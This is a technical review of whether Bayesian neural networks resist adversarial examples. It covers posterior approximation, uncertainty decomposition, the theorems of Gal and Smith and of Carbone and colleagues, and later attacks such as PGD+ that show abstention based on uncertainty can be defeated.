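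Researchers had higher hopes for Bayesian neural networks (BNNs), which average the predictions of many networks. These networks all fit the training data but can disagree elsewhere. If an altered image lies away from the training data, they should disagree about it, and the model can then abstain. Neither of the two theorems that seemed to support this idea covers a network that anyone can build, and the most exact BNNs so far do worse than ordinary networks on some unfamiliar images.

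### From a prior to an averaged prediction

Ordinary training ends with one setting of the weights, although many other settings would fit the training data about as well. A BNN gives every setting a probability. It starts from a prior, p(θ), which the developer chooses before looking at any data. The usual prior is a bell curve centred on zero for each weight. Bayes' rule then updates the prior with the training data, written D here:

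$$p(\theta\mid D)=\frac{p(D\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)}{p(D)}$$

The likelihood, p(D|θ), is the probability that a network with weights θ gives to the training labels. The result, p(θ|D), is the posterior. To classify a new input x, the BNN averages the predictions of all possible networks, weighted by their posterior probabilities:

$$p(y\mid x,D)=\int p(y\mid x,\theta)\,p(\theta\mid D)\,d\theta$$

Suppose there were only three possible settings, A, B and C, with equal prior probabilities and likelihoods in the ratio 5:3:2. Their posterior probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If A gives a new image a 0.9 probability of being a cat, B gives 0.8 and C gives 0.1, the BNN's weighted average is 0.45 + 0.24 + 0.02 = 0.71. Ordinary training would keep only A, the best fit, and answer "cat" with 90% confidence. With an abstention threshold of 0.8, the BNN would abstain on this image while the ordinary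 network would answer.

### Approximating the posterior

A real network has too many possible settings to compute this average exactly, so people average over a limited number of networks. Methods differ in how they choose those networks.

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) approximates the posterior most accurately but takes the most computation. It treats a setting of the weights as a particle on a landscape where more probable settings lie lower. The algorithm gives the particle a random push, simulates its motion in many small steps, and then accepts or rejects its final position. This check corrects the errors caused by the finite step size. If the algorithm runs for long enough, the accepted positions follow the true posterior.

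Each small step of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) requires a gradient over the whole training set. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) ran HMC for a small CIFAR-10 network on 512 of Google's TPU chips. One sample took 70,248 steps, and they kept 720 samples. The whole run needed as much computation as 60 million passes through the training data. Even so, separate runs agreed on most predictions but not on all the weights, so the result is close to the exact posterior but doesn't match it.

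Variational inference replaces sampling with optimisation. The trainer chooses a family of simple distributions, usually an independent bell curve for each weight, and looks for the member q that is closest to the posterior. This amounts to maximising

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log p(D\mid\theta)\big]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q(\theta)\,\|\,p(\theta)\big)$$

The first term rewards weights that fit the data. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far q is from the prior. Variational inference scales to large networks, but a distribution with one peak can't represent a posterior with many. The method also tends to understate uncertainty, as Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues (2025) note in *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks*.

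Monte Carlo dropout needs only one trained network. Dropout normally stops when training ends, but this method keeps it on, so each pass leaves out a different random part of the network. Passing the same image through 100 times gives 100 somewhat different predictions to average. Feng and colleagues describe the method as a particularly simple kind of variational inference.

A deep ensemble consists of several networks with the same architecture, each trained from its own random starting weights, so it requires one full training run per member. Sommer and Rügamer (2026), in *Position*, point out that an ensemble is a valid approximation to the posterior only in special cases. Yet in a comparison by Izmailov and colleagues, a 50-member ensemble made predictions closer to HMC's than variational inference did.

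### Separating disagreement from ambiguity

The averaged prediction alone doesn't show why a BNN is unsure. The sampled networks may all find the image ambiguous, or each may be sure of a different answer. Entropy, written H, can separate the two. It measures how spread out a prediction is, and for two classes it runs from 0 bits for a certain answer to 1 bit for an even split. The total uncertainty is the entropy of the averaged prediction, and it has two parts:

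$$\underbrace{H\big(\mathbb{E}_{\theta}[p(y\mid x,\theta)]\big)}_{\text{total}}=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[H(p(y\mid x,\theta))\big]}_{\text{expected entropy}}+\underbrace{I(y;\theta)}_{\text{mutual information}}$$

The expected entropy is the average uncertainty of the individual networks' predictions, and it represents aleatoric uncertainty. The mutual information represents epistemic uncertainty, and it measures how much the true label would reveal about which weights are right. If all the networks make the same prediction, the label gives no evidence for one over another, so the mutual information is zero.

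| Probability of class 1 from the sampled networks | Average | Total uncertainty | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all give 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| half give 0.99, half give 0.01 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0.08 bits | 0.92 bits |
| all give 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.08 bits | 0.08 bits | 0 bits |

A rule based on the averaged prediction abstains on both of the first two inputs, but mutual information distinguishes them. The first could be an ambiguous digit, and the second could be an image unlike anything in the training data. A detector for adversarial examples should flag only the second.

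The last row shows the result an attacker wants. If the true class is 0, every network predicts the same wrong class, and both measures of uncertainty stay low.

### A theorem about ideal networks

Gal and Smith (2018), in *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples*, prove that a Bayesian neural network with perfect uncertainty has no adversarial examples. Their proof covers two classes and assumes that the model's output p, the probability of class 1, changes continuously with the input and that no training input carries both labels. A prediction counts as confident if p is above 0.9 or below 0.1, though the proof allows other thresholds. Between the thresholds, the model in effect abstains.

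One condition is that the network's output must be invariant to any change that never affects an input's true label, such as shifting a digit slightly. Each training image then also represents all its shifted copies. Every sampled network must fit this enlarged training set perfectly, with p exactly 1 or 0 as the label requires.

Because p is continuous and equals 1 at a training image of class 1, it must stay above 0.9 throughout some ball around that image. Similarly, it stays below 0.1 in a ball around each training image of class 0.

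The other condition is that, outside these balls, the mutual information must be higher than the entropy of a 90–10 prediction, which is about 0.47 bits. Total uncertainty is never smaller than mutual information, so it must also be above 0.47 bits, which is possible only if p lies between 0.1 and 0.9. The model is therefore never confident outside the balls, and inside them it gives the label of the training image at the centre.

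The invariance condition keeps the model useful. Gal and Smith illustrate this with the task of telling two concentric spheres apart. A BNN that ignores rotation needs just one training point from each sphere to classify every point on both. A BNN without this invariance would still be safe, but it would abstain on every point outside its training set.

The uncertainty condition is nearly the same as the conclusion, because assuming that a model is unsure about everything except inputs near its training images already rules out most adversarial examples. Gal and Smith acknowledge that they have not proved that such a network exists, and that in some models uncertainty rises too slowly or not at all. In *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks*, Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues (2020) add that it is unclear how to check the invariance condition in practice, since that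 would mean checking the network against every symmetry of the data.

The theorem also doesn't specify how large the balls are. If they are tiny, the model abstains after changes that nobody can see, which is the fault that Chen and colleagues found in an MNIST defence. If they are large, the ball around a training image of a dog may contain altered pictures that people still recognise as cats. The model would confidently answer "dog" for these, and this would not count as an error under the proof, because the answer matches the training image at the centre. So even an ideal BNN could fail robustness with abstention at a given ε.

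What the theorem does provide is something to measure, namely how quickly uncertainty rises as an image moves away from the training data.

### Near-exact inference and the holes in dropout

Gal and Smith measured this on artificial digits. They trained an image generator on MNIST that produces a digit from two numbers, so every image corresponds to a point on a plane. They generated 5,000 training images from the regions for 0, 1 and 4, and could calculate how probable any image was under this process. As the theory requires, images altered to attack an ordinary network became less probable as the attack went on, and the mutual information of a BNN trained with HMC was higher where images were less probable.

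They then attacked both networks with a gradient method that had won a 2017 competition. The table shows how often the attack changed each network's label and how often random noise of the same size did.

| Network | Attack, ε = 0.1 | Noise, ε = 0.1 | Attack, ε = 0.2 | Noise, ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BNN with HMC | 14% | 10% | 32% | 23% |
| Ordinary network | 52% | 3% | 97% | 3% |

The BNN's uncertainty also rose under the stronger attack, while the ordinary network's confidence in its wrong answers rose to near certainty. But noise alone made the BNN misclassify far more often than the ordinary network. The attack did only slightly better than noise against the BNN, perhaps because there were few adversarial examples to find or because the attack was bad at finding them. It computed each gradient on a single network newly drawn from the posterior, rather than on the average used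 for prediction. It also wasn't designed to keep the BNN's uncertainty low, as a white-box adaptive attack would be. Feng and colleagues later used better attacks to break BNNs trained with HMC.

Dropout did worse even without a gradient attack. When Gal and Smith mapped its mutual information for MNIST, they found "holes", regions far from any training image where HMC's mutual information was high but dropout's was close to zero. An attacker can find these without gradients by computing the model's uncertainty at each point of a grid over the map and picking the low-uncertainty points farthest from the data. The resulting images look like nothing in particular, yet the dropout network gave 76% of them a probability above 0.9, compared with 60% for a gradient attack. The test used only 15 images, so the difference between the two rates means little, but the map shows the holes clearly.

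Different networks have holes in different places, so combining several dropout networks fills some of them. Using four networks instead of one cut the gradient attack's success rate on MNIST from 37% to 26% at ε = 0.1, and from 91% to 79% at ε = 0.175.

The researchers also tried this on photographs of cats and dogs, using mutual information to detect attacked images. They scored it by the chance that an attacked photograph has higher mutual information than an unaltered one, so guessing would score 0.5. One dropout network scored 0.63, and five together scored 0.77. Even the five networks together fall far short of the high uncertainty everywhere away from the data that the theorem requires.

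### When the average gradient is zero

The other theorem concerns the gradient, the attacker's main tool. Carbone and colleagues make the common assumption that natural images form a thin surface, the data manifold, inside the space of all possible images, like a sheet of paper in a room. They consider a limit in which the network is extremely large and the training data cover the whole surface.

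In this limit, every sampled network fits the data perfectly everywhere on the surface. Moving along the surface therefore can't raise the loss, and any remaining gradient must be perpendicular to it. The data don't determine the output off the surface, so if one network's output rises in some direction there, another setting of the weights fits the data equally well and makes the output fall by the same amount. With a prior that favours neither, the two have the same posterior probability, so their gradients cancel and FGSM and PGD have no gradient to follow.

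The 2020 paper showed that every such network has an opposite. According to Bortolussi and colleagues, a group that includes the same researchers, it was still a conjecture that everything cancels across the whole posterior. They prove it for infinitely wide networks when the surface is flat. The average output m of such a BNN is a weighted sum over the training inputs x₁, x₂ and so on:

$$m(x)=\sum_i a_i\,K(x,x_i)$$

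The kernel K measures how similar x is to a training input, and the weights aᵢ don't depend on x. In the simplest case, K is some function g of the product x·xᵢ. The slope of m in a direction v is then

$$\sum_i a_i\,g'(x\cdot x_i)\,(v\cdot x_i)$$

If the training inputs lie on a flat surface through the origin and v is perpendicular to that surface, every product v·xᵢ is zero, and so is the slope. For example, if all the data lie on the line where the two coordinates are equal and v is the direction (1, −1), the product for the training point (2, 2) is 2 − 2 = 0. Real BNN kernels are a little more complicated, but the same cancellation occurs.

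The theorem requires an infinitely wide network, the true posterior and a flat surface, although Bortolussi and colleagues expect the result to hold approximately on curved ones. The gradient vanishes only on average, so single networks drawn from the posterior can still have steep gradients. This average also vanishes only on the surface, and PGD's random starting point is almost certainly off it.

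A zero gradient also doesn't mean there is no adversarial example nearby. Suppose the probability of the correct class is 0.99 − 60t² at a distance t from the surface. The slope at t = 0 is zero, but at t = 0.1 the probability has dropped to 0.39. Since FGSM uses only the sign of the gradient, a gradient that is tiny but not zero can still give it the right direction. Both papers make this last point.

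Their experiments show the average gradient shrinking as they add more sampled networks, as the theorem predicts. In the 2020 tests on MNIST at ε = 0.1, a BNN trained with HMC kept 97% accuracy under PGD but only 85% under random changes of the same size. Carbone and colleagues took this as a sign that gradient attacks no longer worked. But an attack that does worse than random changes may be faulty, and Feng and colleagues later traced the result to errors in the attack code, though they accepted the theory. Bortolussi and colleagues also report that BNNs resist ZOO, an attack that needs no access to gradients. But ZOO estimates the gradient from the model's outputs, so an average gradient near zero would hamper it too.

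Networks whose outputs slope in opposite directions disagree more as an image moves farther off the surface, so the variation that cancels in the average gradient should also raise the mutual information. Neither of the two theorems shows that the mutual information rises fast enough to detect a change of 8/255.

### Exact inference and unfamiliar images

Gal and Smith concluded that BNNs needed better inference, because HMC had none of dropout's holes. The later work on near-exact posteriors makes that harder to believe. The HMC network of Izmailov and colleagues was more accurate than a single network or an ensemble of 50 on ordinary test images from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. But it was the least robust of all the methods tested on images with added noise, blur and other damage, and even one ordinary network did better when the damage was heavy.

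*Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) reports that a BNN was 44% accurate on heavily pixelated CIFAR-10 images, compared with 69% for an ordinary network. On undamaged images, the BNN's accuracy was more than 5 percentage points higher than the ordinary network's.

They trace the problem to weights that the training data leave undetermined. The corner pixels of MNIST digits are always black, which is stored as zero, so the weights that multiply them have no effect on any training prediction. The posterior for these weights is therefore identical to their prior, and HMC gives them random values. If noise later makes a corner pixel grey, those random values affect the rest of the network. Ordinary training instead pushes unused weights towards zero, so the network ignores the noise. The same problem arises for HMC whenever some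 weighted sum of the pixels is constant across the training data.

*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, a 2026 survey, states the usual result that epistemic uncertainty vanishes as data become unlimited. But no quantity of ordinary MNIST digits would determine the weights for the corner pixels, because those pixels are always blank, and an attacker who may change every pixel can change them.

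Many approximations that need less computation avoid this problem, so more exact inference can make a BNN less robust. Izmailov and colleagues propose a prior that keeps weights small in directions in which the training data don't vary, and it improves accuracy on corrupted images. However, if the networks all ignore such a direction, their predictions should also agree when an input changes in that direction, so the prior seems to reduce the disagreement that was supposed to trigger abstention.

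A loss of accuracy would matter less if the BNN recognised when an image was unfamiliar and abstained. Izmailov and colleagues tested this by giving images from other data sets to the CIFAR-10 network and using the network's top probability as the score. The table shows how often a familiar image got a higher score than an unfamiliar one. The Mahalanobis method is a specialised detector for unfamiliar inputs.

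| Unfamiliar images | BNN with HMC | Deep ensemble | Mahalanobis method |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.857 | 0.853 | 0.882 |
| SVHN house numbers | 0.881 | 0.853 | 0.991 |

After the equivalent of 60 million passes through the data, the BNN was barely better than an ensemble at spotting CIFAR-100 images and well behind the specialised method on house numbers. In about one in seven comparisons, a CIFAR-100 image got a higher score than a CIFAR-10 image. Nobody had chosen these images to fool the network, but it still fell well short of being unsure about everything outside its training data.

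### Larger models

Sampling takes much less computation than it did in 2021. Sommer and Rügamer, who argue for its wider use, report that newer samplers take about as long as ordinary training once they have a good starting point. Their examples include an image network with 73 million parameters. In another, the researchers sampled 218 million of the 8 billion parameters in the language model Llama 3. The score for detecting unfamiliar text rose from 0.80 to 0.95, although the model became slightly worse at predicting English.

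The main computational burden now comes when the model is in use, because every sampled network has to process every input. Sommer and Rügamer say a prediction can take up to 1,000 times as much computation as one from a single network. They see a clear use for Bayesian uncertainty when a language model works as a classifier, for example in sorting medical cases. For open-ended writing, where many continuations are acceptable, they think the benefits are still unclear.

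The Laplace approximation, which fits a bell curve around the weights of an already trained network, takes less computation. *Bayesian Mixture of Experts For Large Language Models* (2025) applies it to language models that send each piece of text through a few of many sub-networks, called experts. The method covers only some of the experts' weights and needs only one trained model. On models with up to 16 billion parameters, it improved calibration and outperformed deep ensembles.

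Good calibration on ordinary questions doesn't show that the sampled networks disagree when they are wrong. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) separates the avoidable error of an ensemble's members into a part that shows up as disagreement and a part that all the members share, which disagreement can't reveal however many members there are. Both parts shrink as models grow, but disagreement shrinks more slowly, by about 17% to 37% for a tenfold increase in size, depending on the model family. Disagreement therefore reveals a growing share of the avoidable error, though the size of this effect depends on an uncertain estimate of how predictable text is.

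This applies to ensembles whose members train separately from the start, which takes a lot of compute for large models. To save compute, developers usually train one model part of the way and then continue training several copies of it. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that splitting halfway through training loses about 63% of the disagreement between members. If the copies differ only in small add-on sets of weights, known as LoRA adapters, the remaining disagreement falls by a further factor of two to four. Networks trained in these ways are therefore likely to make the same mistakes, and an attacker needs only one image to which they all give the same wrong answer.

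## Testing whether the uncertainty survives an attack

An attacker can search for such an image. A model computes its uncertainty from the image, just as it computes its answer, so the uncertainty has a gradient too. The attacker can use that gradient to change each pixel in the direction that lowers the uncertainty.

Feng and colleagues built an attack on this basis and tried it on several kinds of BNN. They also checked the code behind earlier claims that BNNs resist attacks, and found that mistakes in the tests explained the results. In their own experiments, PGD cut the accuracy of every BNN to below 7%, and most of the networks assigned less uncertainty to attacked images than to ordinary ones. Adversarially trained networks do better, although their tests have been easier.

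### Causing an error and then hiding it

The attack, PGD+, runs in two stages of 40 steps each. The first stage is ordinary PGD, which changes the image until the model gives a wrong answer. The second stage changes the image further to lower the entropy of the model's averaged prediction. In both stages, the correction step keeps the image within ε of the original.

The attacker has to cause an error before lowering the entropy, because entropy is low whenever the model is confident, whether it is right or wrong. Suppose a two-class model abstains when the entropy is above 0.5 bits. It gives the correct class of an unaltered image a probability of 0.9, so the entropy is 0.47 bits and the model answers. Lowering the entropy at this point would only make the model more confident in the right answer. If the attacker first reduces the probability of the correct class to 0.3, the model favours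 the wrong class but abstains, because the entropy is 0.88 bits. Lowering the entropy from there might reduce the probability to 0.05 and the entropy to 0.29 bits, and the model would then give the wrong answer.

Feng and colleagues found that PGD+ was stronger than both an 80-step attack on the label alone and an attack on a weighted mix of accuracy and uncertainty.

Some attacks change a model's confidence without changing its labels. The attack in Galil and El-Yaniv (2021) raises the model's confidence in its wrong answers and lowers it in its right ones. The model then tends to abstain on images it classifies correctly and answer ones it gets wrong. Accuracy stays the same, so a test that measures only accuracy would miss the attack.

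Anyone measuring robust accuracy with abstention should fix the uncertainty threshold on unaltered images before running the attack. An attack can produce a wrong answer with an uncertainty below the threshold and then return to the right answer in its last steps, so every step is worth checking.

### Mistakes that make an attack look weak

Feng and colleagues drew up a checklist from the errors they found in other people's code. Most of these errors accidentally weaken the attack, so the model looks robust.

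One mistake some testers made was to compute a gradient for each network's loss and average the gradients. A BNN answers with the average of many networks' predictions, so the attacker should raise the loss of that average. Averaging the gradients instead directs the attack at networks that it has already fooled. Suppose two networks give the correct class a probability of 0.9 and a third gives it 0.001. The average is 0.6, so the BNN still answers correctly. If the three are otherwise equally sensitive to the image, averaging their gradients gives the third network about ten times the weight of each of the others. Using the loss of the average gives each of the first two, which the attacker still has to fool, about 90 times the weight of the third.

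Another error is the double softmax. The softmax function turns a network's raw scores into probabilities. Standard attack software takes raw scores and applies softmax to them, but a BNN has to apply softmax before averaging, so its output is already probabilities. Applying softmax again brings those probabilities much closer together. With ten classes, a probability of 1 becomes 0.23 and each 0 becomes 0.085. The loss then runs only from 1.46 for a certain right answer to 2.46 for a certain wrong one, instead of from zero to infinity. Every earlier study that Feng and colleagues re-examined had this error.

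Batch normalisation layers can also mislead a test. During training, they rescale each image using the average and spread of its batch. If they still do this in a test that puts attacked and unaltered images in separate batches, the model can distinguish the two groups by their batch statistics, which it couldn't do in use. The tester should therefore freeze these layers. Dropout and other random parts of the model should stay on, because the model's uncertainty comes from them.

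Gradients can also vanish for numerical reasons. If one class's raw score is 100 above the others, the computer rounds its probability to exactly 1 and the gradient to exactly 0. FGSM and PGD then leave the image unchanged. Feng and colleagues avoided this by dividing the scores by 100 while they computed the attack, then testing the altered images on the original network. They recommend watching the size of the gradient throughout an attack.

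A simple way to check the attack is to enlarge ε until the model fails. If the attacker can turn every picture uniformly grey, accuracy has to fall to the level of guessing, and if it doesn't, the attack is faulty. The tester can then use AutoAttack or attack a single network drawn from the posterior, since a single network has ordinary gradients. The last item on the list is to design the attack for the whole system, as PGD+ does for a model that abstains.

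### What happened to the earlier claims

The best-known claim came from experiments by Carbone and colleagues and Bortolussi and colleagues, who had proved that a BNN's average gradient vanishes in an idealised limit. Their MNIST tests contained the averaging error, the double softmax and vanishing gradients caused by large scores. The table shows the robust accuracy before and after Feng and colleagues corrected these problems.

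| Network | Attack | Reported | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | FGSM | 96.0% | 11.62% |
| HMC | PGD | 97.0% | 2.19% |
| Variational inference | FGSM | 93.6% | 51.45% |
| Variational inference | PGD | 93.8% | 0.07% |

The comparison may not be quite fair, because the original test used ε = 0.1, while Feng and colleagues describe breaking these networks at 0.3. But the errors matter at 0.1 as well. A 2021 paper by Wicker and colleagues used code with the same double softmax and averaging errors. At ε = 0.1, that code gives an HMC network 40% robust accuracy on FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. Feng and colleagues put the true figure at about 6%.

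In another 2018 paper, Smith and Gal reported that a dropout network's epistemic uncertainty could help detect attacks on photographs of cats and dogs. But their code mistakenly left batch normalisation in training mode and clipped the noisy comparison images' pixel values, which ran from 0 to 255, to between 0 and 1. The clipping removed most of the content and made the noisy images nearly identical, so the network was very sure about them. The detector then seemed to accept harmless noise and reject attacks, but it was rejecting unaltered photographs too. With the errors fixed, it did no better than chance, and epistemic uncertainty worked no better than total uncertainty.

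Zhang and colleagues (2021) made a third claim, that an extra penalty during training makes BNNs more robust. Their attack computed its gradient on one randomly chosen network, and each step was large enough to move every pixel to the edge of the ε-ball. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, correcting the attack lowered accuracy from 3.64% to 0.04% under PGD and from 25.3% to 8.63% under FGSM.

None of this affects the theorem about average gradients, but the experiments that seemed to show its effect in real networks no longer count as evidence.

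### New tests of accuracy

Feng and colleagues then trained their own BNNs with four methods: HMC, dropout, variational inference over the weights, and function-space variational inference, which works over the functions that the network computes. The table gives accuracy on unaltered images and under PGD with 40 steps. The CIFAR-10 networks have a larger architecture, which was too big for HMC.

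| Method | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | FashionMNIST, ε = 0.1 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 99.26% → 0.57% | 92.33% → 6.73% | not tested |
| Dropout | 99.39% → 0.52% | 93.04% → 5.37% | 94.12% → 4.23% |
| Variational, weights | 99.21% → 0.64% | 92.58% → 5.50% | 94.75% → 5.25% |
| Variational, functions | 99.27% → 0.60% | 92.58% → 5.45% | 93.48% → 5.18% |
| Ordinary network | 99.34% → 1.10% | 92.27% → 8.02% | 93.46% → 4.74% |

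The BNNs were no more robust than the ordinary network, which kept slightly more accuracy than any of them on the first two data sets. At smaller values of ε, the BNNs still had no clear advantage, and the results depended heavily on training settings and random seeds.

### Scoring the abstentions

To test whether the BNNs would at least abstain on the images they got wrong, Feng and colleagues mixed equal numbers of unaltered and attacked images. They had each model reject the images it was most uncertain about, then measured its accuracy on the rest. They repeated this for every rejection rate from 0% to 99% and averaged the results to get the average selective accuracy.

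Suppose half the test images are attacked, and the model gets every unaltered image right and every attacked image wrong. With no rejections, its accuracy is 50%. Rejecting the half it is most uncertain about raises accuracy to 100% if those are the attacked images, but lowers it to 0% if they are the unaltered ones. Rejecting half at random leaves accuracy at 50% on average.

Feng and colleagues put the best possible average at 87.5% and the worst at 12.5%, assuming that accuracy changes in a straight line as the model rejects more images. But accuracy follows a curve. After a perfect detector has rejected 25 images out of 100, 50 of the remaining 75 answers are right, which is 67% rather than the 75% a straight line would give. The exact limits are about 84.7% and 15.3%, so some of the scores below are closer to the worst case than they look.

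| Method under PGD+ | MNIST | FashionMNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 60.16% | 41.30% | not tested |
| Dropout | 27.33% | 28.89% | 19.73% |
| Variational, weights | 20.28% | 24.92% | 19.89% |
| Variational, functions | 17.52% | 24.17% | 20.09% |

All but one of these scores are worse than random rejection. A user who relied on the uncertainty would mostly throw out the good images and keep the attacked ones.

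An attack hardly needs to target the uncertainty to damage it. Ordinary PGD brought the CIFAR-10 scores down to between 20% and 23%. PGD keeps increasing the loss after the label has changed, which makes the classifier more confident in the wrong answer. For dropout on MNIST, PGD was slightly more damaging than PGD+, lowering the score to 24.58%, which is a reason to run both.

Weak attacks give very different results. Under FGSM, scores ranged from 62% to 89%, and with random noise in place of an attack they were nearly 98% or higher. FGSM left many answers correct, and it didn't make the model surer of the wrong ones than of its answers to unaltered images. Several early studies that reported good detection used only FGSM.

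Feng and colleagues also attacked pictures that belong to none of the model's classes. They gave MNIST networks pictures of clothing, altering only those pictures to lower the networks' uncertainty about them. HMC's score dropped from 83.92% to 47.16%, and the other methods ended between 15% and 20%. CIFAR-10 networks given altered house numbers scored about 15.3%, the worst possible score, which means their outputs were less uncertain for practically every house number than for the kinds of images they were trained to classify.

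### How much this shows about ideal networks

HMC did much better than the other methods at detection, though not at accuracy. Its 60% detection score on MNIST means the uncertainty still carried some information after an attack designed to remove it. This fits Gal and Smith's view that better inference leaves fewer holes for an attacker to use. But on FashionMNIST, HMC also did worse than chance at detection.

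The HMC networks in this test, which had about 100,000 parameters, also fell short of exact inference. The appendix of Feng and colleagues describes a run on 10,000 training images that discarded 100 samples and kept 100, with 20 steps for each, or about 4,000 steps in total. The CIFAR-10 run of Izmailov and colleagues took more than 50 million. The appendix gives this network's accuracy as about 96%, but the main results give 99.26%, so it is unclear which settings produced the main results. The networks also used ReLU units, which is a further reason for doubt given the title of *Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on ReLU Neural Networks is Inefficient* (2024).

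Gal and Smith's theorem therefore still holds, but it describes networks that nobody has built. Whether a large network with near-exact inference would pass the test is an open question, as Feng and colleagues acknowledge. But there is no longer evidence that the BNNs people can train today come close enough to the ideal to be safe.

Gaussian processes are another way to approach the ideal. A BNN becomes a Gaussian process when its layers are infinitely wide. Gaussian processes need no sampling of weights, although classification still requires some approximation. Grosse, Pfaff and colleagues (2017) reported in *How Wrong Am I?* that even simple uncertainty thresholds rejected adversarial examples in many cases.

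A year later, much the same group reached a gloomier conclusion by aiming at the uncertainty. Grosse, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings*, looked for the smallest change δ that makes the model confidently wrong without making it more uncertain than before:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\|_2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \text{confidence}(x+\delta)>0.95,\quad \text{uncertainty}(x+\delta)\le\text{uncertainty}(x)$$

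The attack succeeded on every input tested, though the classifier's confidence in the wrong class often stopped just short of the target, at about 0.948. Requiring the attack to keep the uncertainty low as well barely increased the size of the change to the input. The average change rose from 0.029 to 0.030 for telling 3s from 8s and stayed at 0.053 for 1s and 9s.

The altered inputs also fooled BNNs that the attack had never seen. The BNNs were often confident in their errors on these inputs, but usually unsure of their errors on adversarial examples made for an ordinary network. Keeping the posterior secret may therefore not protect a BNN. The tasks had two classes and only 750 training examples, so the results are weak evidence about large image classifiers.

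*Adversarial Vulnerability Bounds for Gaussian Process Classification* (2019) gives a formal guarantee, or certificate, against attacks that change a confident prediction of one class into a confident prediction of the other. Strengthening the certificate lowers accuracy and takes more computation.

### Later attacks and a Bayesian defence

Work since 2024 has mostly confirmed the problem. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025) describes an attacker who chooses an entire target distribution for the model's prediction, then alters the image until the prediction comes close to it. To hide that an image is unfamiliar, the attacker chooses a target that puts all the probability on one class. The attacker only needs to be able to sample from the model's predictions.

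The test used a small MNIST network trained with variational inference, with handwritten digits as familiar images and printed letters as unfamiliar ones. At an ℓ2 distance of 0.5, the attack almost erased the difference in entropy between digits and letters. For comparison, changing every pixel of an MNIST image by 0.3 amounts to an ℓ2 distance of 8.4. Raising the entropy of digits was easier than lowering that of letters, so it is easier for an attacker to make the model abstain on familiar images than to stop it abstaining on unfamiliar ones.

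Deep ensembles have the same weakness. Feng and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which Zeng and colleagues broke the ensembles' ability to recognise unfamiliar images.

The same Spanish group proposed a defence in *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025). They treat the attack as uncertain and train a BNN on altered images drawn from a distribution of possible attacks. On MNIST, with an ℓ2 distance of 2, training on their best-performing mixture of attacks raised accuracy under PGD from 6% to 70%, and accuracy on unaltered images was 97%.

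They also report 87% under PGD+, but the second half of their version of the attack raises the entropy, whereas the original lowers it. Raising the entropy tends to make a confident wrong answer less confident. Even their undefended network scored 53% under this attack, compared with 6% under plain PGD. The defence may well work, but these figures don't show how well it resists an attacker who wants confident errors.

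### Uncertainty after adversarial training

Adversarial training was designed to keep predicted labels correct under attack, but it also makes uncertainty harder to manipulate. In *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024) tested 23 adversarially trained models from RobustBench. For each image, they used 150 steps of PGD to find the highest and lowest entropy an attacker could reach, and called the difference the uncertainty span. For all but one model, the average span was between about 15% and 40% of the largest possible span, on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

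Their explanation is that adversarial training makes models less confident. Suppose an image truly belongs to class A with probability z, and an attacker can shift the model's output by β. For two classes, the output that minimises the worst-case loss is

$$\alpha=z-\beta(2z-1)$$

If z is 0.9 and β is 0.1, the best output is 0.82 instead of 0.9. An attacker who wants a very confident answer must then move the output further. Raising the entropy also becomes harder, because entropy is highest at the boundary between classes and adversarial training leaves fewer images that an attacker can move to that boundary. The derivation assumes that training reaches an equilibrium, which real training may not do.

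A small span is not always a good sign. The model with the smallest span has an architecture known to hide its gradients, so Ledda and colleagues mark its result as unreliable. The model with the next smallest span had an average confidence 39 percentage points below its accuracy, and its uncertainty was steady partly because it was high on nearly every input.

Robust accuracy doesn't guarantee steady uncertainty either. One CIFAR-10 model with 64% robust accuracy had the largest span of any model on that data set. Before an attack, an image from an unfamiliar class had higher entropy than one from a familiar class in 84% of comparisons. After an attack at 8/255, this fell to 35%, which is worse than guessing. For another model with 66% robust accuracy, the figure fell only from 83% to 68%.

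Ledda and colleagues lowered the entropy of whatever answer the model already gave, without first causing an error, so their results don't show whether adversarially trained models are unsure about the mistakes an attacker causes.

*Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt, 2026) comes closer to answering this. The researchers trained CIFAR-10 models with six existing kinds of adversarial training and ranked the models' answers under AutoAttack at 8/255 by entropy. Higher robust accuracy didn't reliably bring a better ranking. One newer method beat standard adversarial training by nearly two points of accuracy, averaged over unaltered and attacked images, but its ranking led to slightly more accepted errors.

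To keep the error rate at 5% on attacked images, three of the stronger models could answer only 18%, 23% and 26% of them. They classified about half of the attacked images correctly, so with a perfect ranking they could have answered more than half, but many of their errors were too confident for the threshold to reject.

Sournac and colleagues improved on this with an evidential network, which estimates its uncertainty in a single pass. It outputs an amount of evidence for each class, adds 1 to each amount, and divides each result by their total to get probabilities. With ten classes and no evidence, every class gets 0.1. With 90 units of evidence for one class and none for the rest, that class gets 91/100, or 0.91. A higher total indicates lower uncertainty about the image.

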